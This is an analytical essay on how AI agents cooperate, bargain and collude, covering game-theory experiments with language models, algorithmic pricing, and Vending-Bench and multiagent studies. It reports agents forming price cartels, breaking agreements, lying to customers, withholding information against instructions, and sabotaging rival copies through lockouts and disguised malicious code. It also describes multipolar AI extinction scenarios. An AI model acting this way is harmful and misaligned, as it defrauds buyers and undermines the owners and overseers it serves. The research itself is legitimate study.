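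Each player must be able to check that the other's representative follows this instruction, and the loser must accept the draw. The scheme also doesn't help them choose a fair division. Clifton mentions a related proposal, *surrogate goals*, for dealing with threats. An AI would respond to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, just as it would to a threat against what its owner values. A rival could then get the same concessions with the harmless threat, and carrying it out would hurt nobody.

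### When there are many agents

A deal among more agents needs more signatures, which can make it harder to reach. Suppose a hundred firms share a river, and each firm that expands gains 2 but causes pollution that reduces every firm's profit by 0.05, including its own. If all of them expand, each gains 2 and loses 5, so it ends up 3 worse off than if none had. If 60 firms sign a pact not to expand and the other 40 expand, each signer is better off by 1 than if all had expanded, but each of the others is better off by 3. Every firm would therefore prefer that others sign while it stays out. If each signs on condition that all hundred do, no firm gains by staying out, but any firm can then hold up the deal by demanding better terms.

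Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells stories in which AI leads to human extinction but no single person or machine causes it. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that continues much as before whichever agents carry out its parts, and Critch gives wars and economies as obvious examples. In one story, automated companies trade more and more with one another because the fastest producers win the business. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

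Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that this wouldn't happen if each company's AI really served its owners. Competition would make companies produce and invest heavily, but it wouldn't determine what they did with the proceeds. An AI chief executive that saw disaster coming would tell its board, and if food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Christiano concluded that the AIs in the story must have had the wrong goals. He thought competition among well-behaved AIs was more likely to do harm through war or insecure property rights.

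Critch replied that he had meant to describe a failure of bargaining, in which each board lets its AI act faster and with less consultation because rival boards do the same, although all of them would prefer to slow down together. He also treated serving one's owners as a matter of degree, since small imperfections can add up over a million decisions. Both men thought that supporting people would require very few resources in the long run, but they disagreed about whether companies that ignored human needs could gain a decisive lead early on.

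Christiano's objection applies to agents that serve people, so it is less reassuring about agents that want only profit or paperclips. A hundred such agents that all depended on one power grid would have good reason to agree to protect it, but no comparable reason to protect drinking water that only people need.

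## Do more intelligent players cooperate more in experiments?

Researchers can't yet test superintelligent agents, but they can check whether more intelligent people and more capable language models cooperate more. The answer depends largely on whether the players will meet again. When they will, cooperating can be in each player's own interest, and a more intelligent player may realize this sooner.

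### People in repeated games

*Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments that universities ran on their students between 1959 and 2003. Jones measured ability by each university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100 points higher that average was. But selective universities differ from others in many ways, so something besides intelligence could explain part of the difference in cooperation.

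Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) could rule out more of these explanations because they formed the groups themselves. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, they gave participants a reasoning test and put high scorers and low scorers in separate sessions. People in each session then played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another round with the same partner.

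Both kinds of group cooperated about equally often at first. With experience, the high scorers came to cooperate almost all the time, while the low scorers cooperated less often. The gap came from small differences in how people responded to a partner who had just cooperated, which added up over many games.

When the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 50 per cent, the two kinds of group no longer differed. Intelligence mattered most in games where a player must give up a gain now to avoid a larger loss later. The high scorers were better at getting the benefits of cooperation when the game was likely to last long enough to make it worthwhile, but they don't seem to have been kinder in general. They were also playing with other high scorers.

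Neither study shows what more intelligent people do when they play each other only once. According to a review of past experiments cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, people in general cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-shot dilemmas. If some people cooperate only because they misunderstand the game, more intelligence would make people cooperate less.

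### Language models in a single game

The fullest comparison of one-shot and repeated play by language models comes from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before it answers and one that doesn't. The models played four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector got 3 and its victim 0.
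- In the public goods game, each of three players could keep one unit or put it into a pool, which grew by half before all three shared it equally. A player got back only half of what it put in.
- The Traveler's Dilemma was a small version with the numbers 2 to 5.
- In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided whether to share the returns. Keeping the returns always paid the second player more, so the first had no good reason to invest.

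Each model's goal, as set in the prompts, was to maximise its own total points. The prompts used neutral labels for the actions and left out the games' names, so that a model couldn't simply repeat what it had read about a famous game. Every combination of models played each game three times.

With nothing added to the games, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated. It cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it did so about a fifth of the time, and this lowered its score. In the prisoner's dilemma it averaged 0.72 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everybody had defected, while Claude averaged 1.28. Kundu and colleagues had found the same difference between GPT-4o and newer models in their one-shot game when they didn't mention similarity.

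The prompts told the models to care only about points. Experimenters can't give people a new goal just by telling them to have it, so it would be unfair to conclude that the models are less caring than people. But the instruction makes the experiment more relevant to agents with simple fixed goals. If better reasoning were enough to make selfish players cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, the newer models should have cooperated more than GPT-4o. They cooperated far less, and almost none of their answers mentioned trust or the good of the group.

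### Giving the models a reason to cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games in ways that can make cooperation worthwhile. In the repeated games, the same players met again with 80 per cent probability and could see the last three rounds. With these payoffs, a discount factor of only 1/2 is enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In the reputation games, players changed partners every round but could see how a new partner had recently behaved. In one version, they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, and so on.

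In the other two changes, the models still met only once, but they could use a mediator or a contract that set payments between them. Each model proposed its own mediator or contract, and all of them voted. They then played with the winning proposal, which any model could still decline to use.

The table below converts the average payoffs to a scale on which 0 means that everyone defected and 100 that everyone cooperated.

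| Added to the game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Reputation, longer chain of records | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Repetition increased cooperation much less in the public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma. One likely reason is that a player in the public goods game can punish a free-rider only by withholding its own contribution, which also hurts the third player. In the Traveler's Dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often undercut in the first round, before anyone had undercut them.

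Reputation did worst of the four changes, although Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four can support full cooperation. A bad record is hard to interpret, because a player that defected last round may have been cheating or punishing a cheat. The longer chain of records should have helped the models tell these apart, but they did worse with it. They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising the chance of another round from 70 to 90 per cent lowered the score with simple records from 54 to 32, although a longer future gives a player more reason to protect its reputation. These look like mistakes, since a selfish player that understood the game would have no reason to behave this way.

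Contracts worked best overall. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the contracts the models proposed made contributing at least as good as keeping the money, whatever the others did. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent made cooperating at least as good as defecting. The trust game was harder, and most models wrote such contracts only 50 to 67 per cent of the time. Contracts also let some models profit from others. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had kept their money, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Both averages varied a great deal between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice.

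With a mediator, Claude and the two Gemini versions scored 85 to 87 and GPT-5.2 scored 76, compared with 58 for Qwen and 24 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o, which had cooperated most in the plain one-shot games, did worst when cooperation was in its own interest. It sometimes identified using the mediator as the dominant strategy, then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". The better models mostly justified their choices by their own payoff, with or without the added devices. This fits Proto and colleagues' finding that ability raised cooperation among people only when the future made it worthwhile.

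The researchers also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models scored highest. In the plain games, the average score fell from 7 to 2 because models that cooperated lost users. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it rose to 99 or 100. Competition among models therefore favours undercutting when undercutting scores higher, but it can favour cooperation when one of these mechanisms already makes cooperating the better strategy. The simulations included only six models, and none was designed to exploit a badly written contract.

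Tewolde and colleagues left plain conversation out of their comparison because defection remains the dominant strategy when nobody enforces promises. Talk can still help in a stag hunt. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) found that letting each model send one word before a four-player stag hunt raised cooperation from 0 to 48 per cent.

### Ten rounds and a known end

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports a much larger experiment, in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games and knew exactly when each game would end. Most games lasted ten rounds. The models performed similarly in auctions and in games that reward thinking several steps ahead, but in the ten games that test cooperation, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

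Greater ability doesn't explain this spread. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 per cent for Gemini 3. Three pairs of models also allow a more direct test, since one member of each pair reasons at length before answering:

| Model | Cooperation without long reasoning | Cooperation with it |
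|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 31.0% | 36.6% |

In all three pairs, the reasoning version did better in the games that reward thinking ahead. It cooperated about as much as the other version, except in the DeepSeek pair, where it cooperated modestly more.

The study plausibly attributes most of the spread in cooperation to each developer's training, but some of its comparisons are uneven. The cheaper models played both one another and simple programs such as tit-for-tat, while nine stronger models, including all the most cooperative Claude models, played only the programs. Claude Opus 4.6's opponent had cooperated in the previous round 72 per cent of the time, compared with only 50 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5's. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's, and Haiku had responded to each move as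 it did in the study, it would have cooperated about half the time instead of 40 per cent. That accounts for roughly a third of the gap between the two models, although an opponent's cooperation also depends on how the model treats it.

The last round is the most revealing because it is a one-shot game between players who have a history. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time, and its written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in round 9 but never in round 10, the last round. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

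If Claude understood the last round, it was not simply maximising its payoff, and its training had probably given it some preference for fairness. But the study couldn't rule out that Claude had failed to think the ending through. In either case, its behaviour is poor evidence about what an agent that wants only profit would do. Gemini 3 Pro played more like the self-interested players in the model of Kreps and colleagues, who cooperate to keep a good reputation until it no longer benefits them.

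GPT-5 Nano's play matches backward induction, but it wasn't a good way to earn points. In the study's standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player that always defects gets 14 points, while one that cooperates until the last round and then defects gets 32. Always defecting is a best reply to an opponent that always defects, but many opponents in this experiment did not. GPT-5 Nano hardly changed its play when its opponent cooperated, so it seems to have been following a fixed habit.

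### When models remember more

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that players often cooperated less when they could see more past rounds, even though retaliation requires memory. They tested seven openly available models on the same four kinds of game as *CoopEval*. They had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of another round after each, and told them to aim for the highest long-term reward. They varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80.

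With no record of past rounds, the models mostly defected, as theory predicts. They usually began to cooperate when they could see two past rounds. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the record grew longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21 per cent when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more as the record grew.

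Liu and colleagues suggest that a single odd defection sets off retaliation, and the record of both then stays in the prompt for dozens of rounds. A model with a short memory soon loses that record, which has an effect similar to forgiveness. When the researchers kept the prompts equally long but replaced the real record with an invented one full of cooperation, the models cooperated much more again. Much of the decline in cooperation therefore came from the record's content rather than its length. Asking the models to answer without writing out their reasoning also often reduced the decline.

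The researchers also trained one model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in the public goods game. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game, even though three of the four games had not appeared in the training. Because 98 per cent of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, the model may mostly have picked up a general tendency to cooperate rather than learned to plan ahead.

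A flawless reasoner could avoid this trap by acting as though it remembered only the last two rounds. But a long memory helps players only if they also have a way to return to cooperation, and two agents that had both committed to grim trigger would have none. After one accidental cut, they would keep undercutting each other, however well they reasoned.

In Proto and colleagues' experiment, the high scorers became more cooperative than the low scorers only over many games, as they learned how their partners responded. A language model in these experiments is given a record of its current game but learns nothing from one game to the next, so even an able model can't improve in this way.

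### When helping costs nothing

Models can also fail to cooperate when they have nothing to gain from refusing. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten copies of a model 100 pieces of information to share out and a stream of tasks that each required four pieces. An agent that sent a piece kept a copy and lost nothing by sharing it. Every agent had instructions to maximise the whole group's revenue. Agents that asked for what they needed, sent what others asked for and submitted finished tasks could complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

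The researchers also ran two versions that separated unwillingness to cooperate from incompetence. In one, the system sent all requests automatically, so the models mainly had to answer them. In the other, the system answered every request automatically, so the models only had to ask and finish their tasks. The table shows results for five of the eight models, as percentages of the 204 tasks.

| Model | Ordinary version | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
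|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 could clearly do the work, since it reached 95 per cent when the system answered requests on the other agents' behalf. It failed because its copies didn't give one another what they needed. In 39 per cent of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece "a great bargaining chip". GPT-4.1 mini did badly even when every request got an answer, so it failed mostly because it couldn't do the work well.

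The separation isn't perfect. In the ordinary version, o3-mini answered about 95 per cent of the requests it received, but its output fell from 50 to 17 per cent when the system sent everyone's requests automatically. A model unwilling to share would not have answered so many requests in the ordinary version, so the large number of automatic requests may have confused o3-mini or changed how it interpreted the task.

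The title's suggestion that more capable models cooperate less is based mainly on o3 doing worse than o3-mini. Across all eight models, Yadav and colleagues found almost no relationship between general ability and output, and eight models would be too few to establish one anyway.

This wasn't a prisoner's dilemma, because withholding a piece of information earned the sender nothing directly. An agent that cared only about its own revenue might still have tried to trade information for favours, but o3 had instructions to serve the group, which meant sharing freely. It seems to have bargained out of habit when it didn't need to. When the researchers spelled out the three steps of asking, sending and submitting, its output rose from 17 to about 31 per cent of the maximum. When they paid it a bonus for each piece it sent, worth a tenth of a finished task, output rose to about 49 per cent.

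## What do AI agents do when they set prices against one another?

In most of the experiments so far, the models chose between a few labelled actions and knew the payoffs. A seller in a market can pick any price, including one a cent below its rival's, and has to learn from experience how customers and rivals respond. Businesses have let software set prices for years, and economists were studying such software before language models could do the same.

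### Programs that learned by trial and error

Emilio Calvano and three other economists published the best-known experiment in 2020. They simulated a market with two sellers, each run by a Q-learning program. Such a program estimates what each price will earn in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and corrects its estimates as the profits come in. The programs' only goal was profit, and they could not communicate, but after long training their prices settled above the competitive level. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), when the researchers then forced one program to cut its price, its rival retaliated. The punishment faded over several rounds, and the high price returned. The programs seemed to have learned on their own the kind of retaliation that makes it rational not to undercut.

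But a program can also hold its price because it has not learned that cutting would earn more. Suppose seller A's program tried cutting only early on, when B was cutting too. With the payoffs in the standard table, it has recorded about 1 for cutting and 3 for holding. It therefore keeps holding and never learns that a cut would now earn 4. If B's program has the same gap in its records, both sellers earn 3 without either program threatening to retaliate.

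In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated Calvano's experiment and saw the same response to a forced price cut. They then switched off the learning and tested the finished programs. The punishment deterred only a cut that no profit maximiser would have chosen, so they concluded that high prices survived because the programs never tried the cuts that would have been profitable. This fits with *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), which reports that Q-learning sellers do not collude if they try random prices often enough.

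Other programs do sometimes learn real deterrence. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a more advanced learning method and found that the sellers' punishments made a one-round price cut unprofitable in 36 per cent of simulations. When punishments didn't support the high prices, a cut would typically have raised profit by only hundredths of a per cent, a gain that is easy to miss.

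Which explanation is right affects what we should expect from more capable agents. A better reasoner would also hold its price if retaliation is keeping the price up, but would be the first to cut if the cause is ignorance.

Evidence from real markets fits either explanation. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

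### Two copies of GPT-4

Many economists doubted that firms would rely on Q-learning programs, because they need long and costly training and rivals can exploit them easily. Language models need no special training to set a price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. Each copy saw the prices from the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and wrote itself notes for the next round. The researchers instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning retaliation or saying that the rival was a computer. The copies could communicate only through their prices.

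Each unit in this market costs 1 to supply. Two sellers that met only once would charge about 1.47 in equilibrium, while a cartel would charge about 1.93. Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions. One repeated that profit came first, and the sellers earned nearly as much as a cartel. The other included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, and the sellers charged 1.69 on average and earned a little over half of the extra profit a cartel would have earned. The reminder gave GPT-4 no new information, so it must have worked by changing which information influenced its prices.

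The models rarely mentioned price wars in their notes, but of the 239 sentences that did, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers went back to early rounds and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The seller then charged about 0.04 more on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount.

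The fear of a price war was probably exaggerated. With the first version of the instructions, when one seller lowered its price by 0.10, the other lowered its own by only about 0.01 in the next round, and would lower it by about 0.02 in total if this continued for many rounds. If a rival reacted that mildly to every cut, a seller charging 1.80 could lower its price permanently to 1.60 and earn about 6 per cent more per round, even after the rival had responded. These responses are averages, so they might hide harsher reactions to large cuts. But when the researchers gave the two sellers different versions of the instructions, the seller with the second version charged less and earned more.

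Fish and colleagues also told some of the sellers to prefer profit sooner rather than later. This should have encouraged undercutting, but the average price stayed at 1.69. These sellers mentioned price wars more often than before, perhaps because the instruction made them think about the future.

In 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length and given the first version of the instructions. Its average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the cartel price. So a much more capable model also kept prices up, although it was playing against a copy of itself.

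### When the sellers run different models

Lee put four sellers in a similar market and varied which models ran them. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 Nano and a small DeepSeek model, all with reasoning off or set to the minimum. Each line-up played 20 games of 200 rounds each. The sellers again aimed for long-run profit and couldn't communicate.

With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and a cartel would charge 2.05. If all four charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 per round. If only one drops its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each, so the temptation to undercut resembles the one in the standard table.

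The table below shows eight of Lee's eleven line-ups. In the profit column, 0 means the sellers earned what they would under competition, and 100 means they earned as much as a cartel would. In the last column, 0 means buyers did as badly as they would under a cartel, and 100 means they did as well as they would under competition.

| Sellers | Average price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
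| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79 | 21 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72 | −19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24 | 76 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15 | −11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92 | −1 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73 | 32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33 | 69 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2 | 94 |

The GPT sellers' prices usually drifted so far above the cartel's that customers stopped buying, which hurt both sides. This overpricing, rather than a price war, caused the sellers' poor profits.

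Gemini always opened at 3.00, and in four of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, all four sellers stayed there, earning less than half of what they would have earned under competition. A seller that cut its price to 2.05 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned more than 13 times as much in that round, but the sellers described their situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no seller had reason to leave. Like some of the Q-learning programs, they kept their prices up because they hadn't found out what a cut would earn.

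In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference was enough to give DeepSeek's sellers 87 per cent of the extra profit they would have made in a cartel, while Gemini's got 59 per cent. In markets with only DeepSeek sellers, the figure was 24 per cent. DeepSeek did far better in the mixed markets because Gemini kept prices high. After the first 30 rounds, a Gemini seller that was undercut lowered its own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time.

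That tolerance wasn't necessarily a mistake. Gemini's sellers earned less than the 72 per cent they averaged among themselves, but much more than they would have earned in a lasting price war. Retaliation would have helped them only if DeepSeek had then matched their price instead of cutting again. Economists have long known that a firm that raises prices first may earn less than the firms that follow with slightly lower prices.

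Lee found a clear difference in profit between the two models in all six pairings. DeepSeek earned more than the other three, Claude earned more than Gemini and GPT, and Gemini earned more than GPT. The evidence on how mixing models affects overall prices is weaker, because most of the differences could be due to chance after accounting for the number of comparisons. Larger models that reason before they answer might behave differently.

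### Promises between vending machines

The sellers in these markets could signal only through their prices. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena in which the sellers can also write to one another. Each AI agent manages a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year, and Andon Labs judges it by how much money it has at the end. TechFeed describes a version in which the agents could send emails, trade goods and transfer money, and knew that their competitors were AIs but not which models.

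In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel. According to Claude World, it persuaded the other three agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When they agreed, it wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

A run in July 2026 went differently. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, writes that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and promised the others they would all sell out at a profit within days. Once they agreed, Sol lowered its own price to $2.14.

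The cut reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents to 64, so Sol needed to sell only 1.6 per cent more drinks to increase its profit. Its argument for the minimum price was sound, since all three could have profited from it. But the agreement also let Sol know what its rivals would charge, and they couldn't go lower without breaking their word. Sol had persuaded them to create the situation in which a lone defector earns 4. George Hotz had expected superintelligences to treat one another this way.

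Vending Times reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements during the year, compared with two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. One run can't show whether breaking agreements increased profits, since the agents also differed in how well they bought and sold. But the agents broke agreements even though they had months of further dealings ahead, which should have made a good reputation valuable.

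More capable models have not become steadily more willing to form cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models did, and that it made less money. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Differences in training probably explain much of this variation between models, as they seem to in the matrix games.

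A wider study suggests that agents' misconduct depends on their goal as well as on the model. Boles describes the experiment in *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung had 20 models run a simulated vending business at Harvard Business School. They asked the agents to maximise profit for a year, and neither told them to break rules nor forbade it. Some of the agents lied, denied customers refunds and colluded on prices. Soltes told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that they did so deliberately to raise profits.

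The word "deliberately" may be too strong if the evidence is what the models wrote, because a model's stated reasons don't always match what produced its choice. A model might also treat a simulation as a game in which breaking a promise harms nobody. Still, in both sets of experiments, agents told to pursue profit colluded without anyone suggesting it.

### Agents that think alike

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents sold in the same market. Each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched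 one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

Anthropic attributes this partly to how similarly the agents behave. They didn't need to negotiate a common price if each would have picked the same one anyway. But similarity doesn't always lead to the better outcome. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. In another experiment, agents shared a computer system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. Each agent had a reason to send more requests if the others did, and with no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

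Anthropic also gave agents goals that could not all be achieved. It told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. At first none knew about the others, but they soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Some locked the others out of their accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work, or disguised malicious code as another agent's.

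Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its 120 runs, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare how fast the program ran in each language and keep the fastest version. Optimists had imagined superintelligences settling a war in a similar way. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but it would probably win, as one would expect of a self-interested bargainer.

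The losers then gave up their own assignments, although Anthropic's account describes nothing that forced them to. An agent with a fixed goal would have accepted defeat only if it expected to do worse by continuing to fight. More capable agents weren't always gentler. Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating.

### What the buyers lose

A deal between sellers can look good because the payoff table leaves out the buyers. In Lee's market, the four sellers together earn about 0.48 more per round at the cartel price than at the competitive price, while the buyers lose about 0.66. Buyers lose more than sellers gain because almost a quarter of them buy nothing at the cartel price, compared with less than 2 per cent at the competitive price.

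Both buyers and sellers would be better off than under the cartel if the buyers paid the sellers 0.5 per round to compete, but it is hard for thousands of customers to organise this because each would prefer to let the others pay. Customers usually have to rely on competition law instead, which the new sellers may escape. *Learning to Charge More* explains that the law generally requires an agreement, so sellers that keep prices high without communicating are usually acting lawfully. The emails about a $2.15 minimum would be evidence of an agreement between human firms, but matching prices to the penny from a public list probably would not.

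Lee also points out that a regulator looking for the seller that raised prices would find Gemini, which profited less than DeepSeek, while a search for the most profitable seller would lead to one that had stayed slightly below the leader's price. The owners may not have intended any of this. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it answered that it would not.

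But buyers don't benefit from every failure to cooperate. When agents compete by lowering quality, as in Conitzer and Oesterheld's game, the people who use the service lose too and would welcome a deal between the agents. The program's owner in Anthropic's experiment was in the same position, because three agents kept shutting down one another's work and nobody ended up with a working version.
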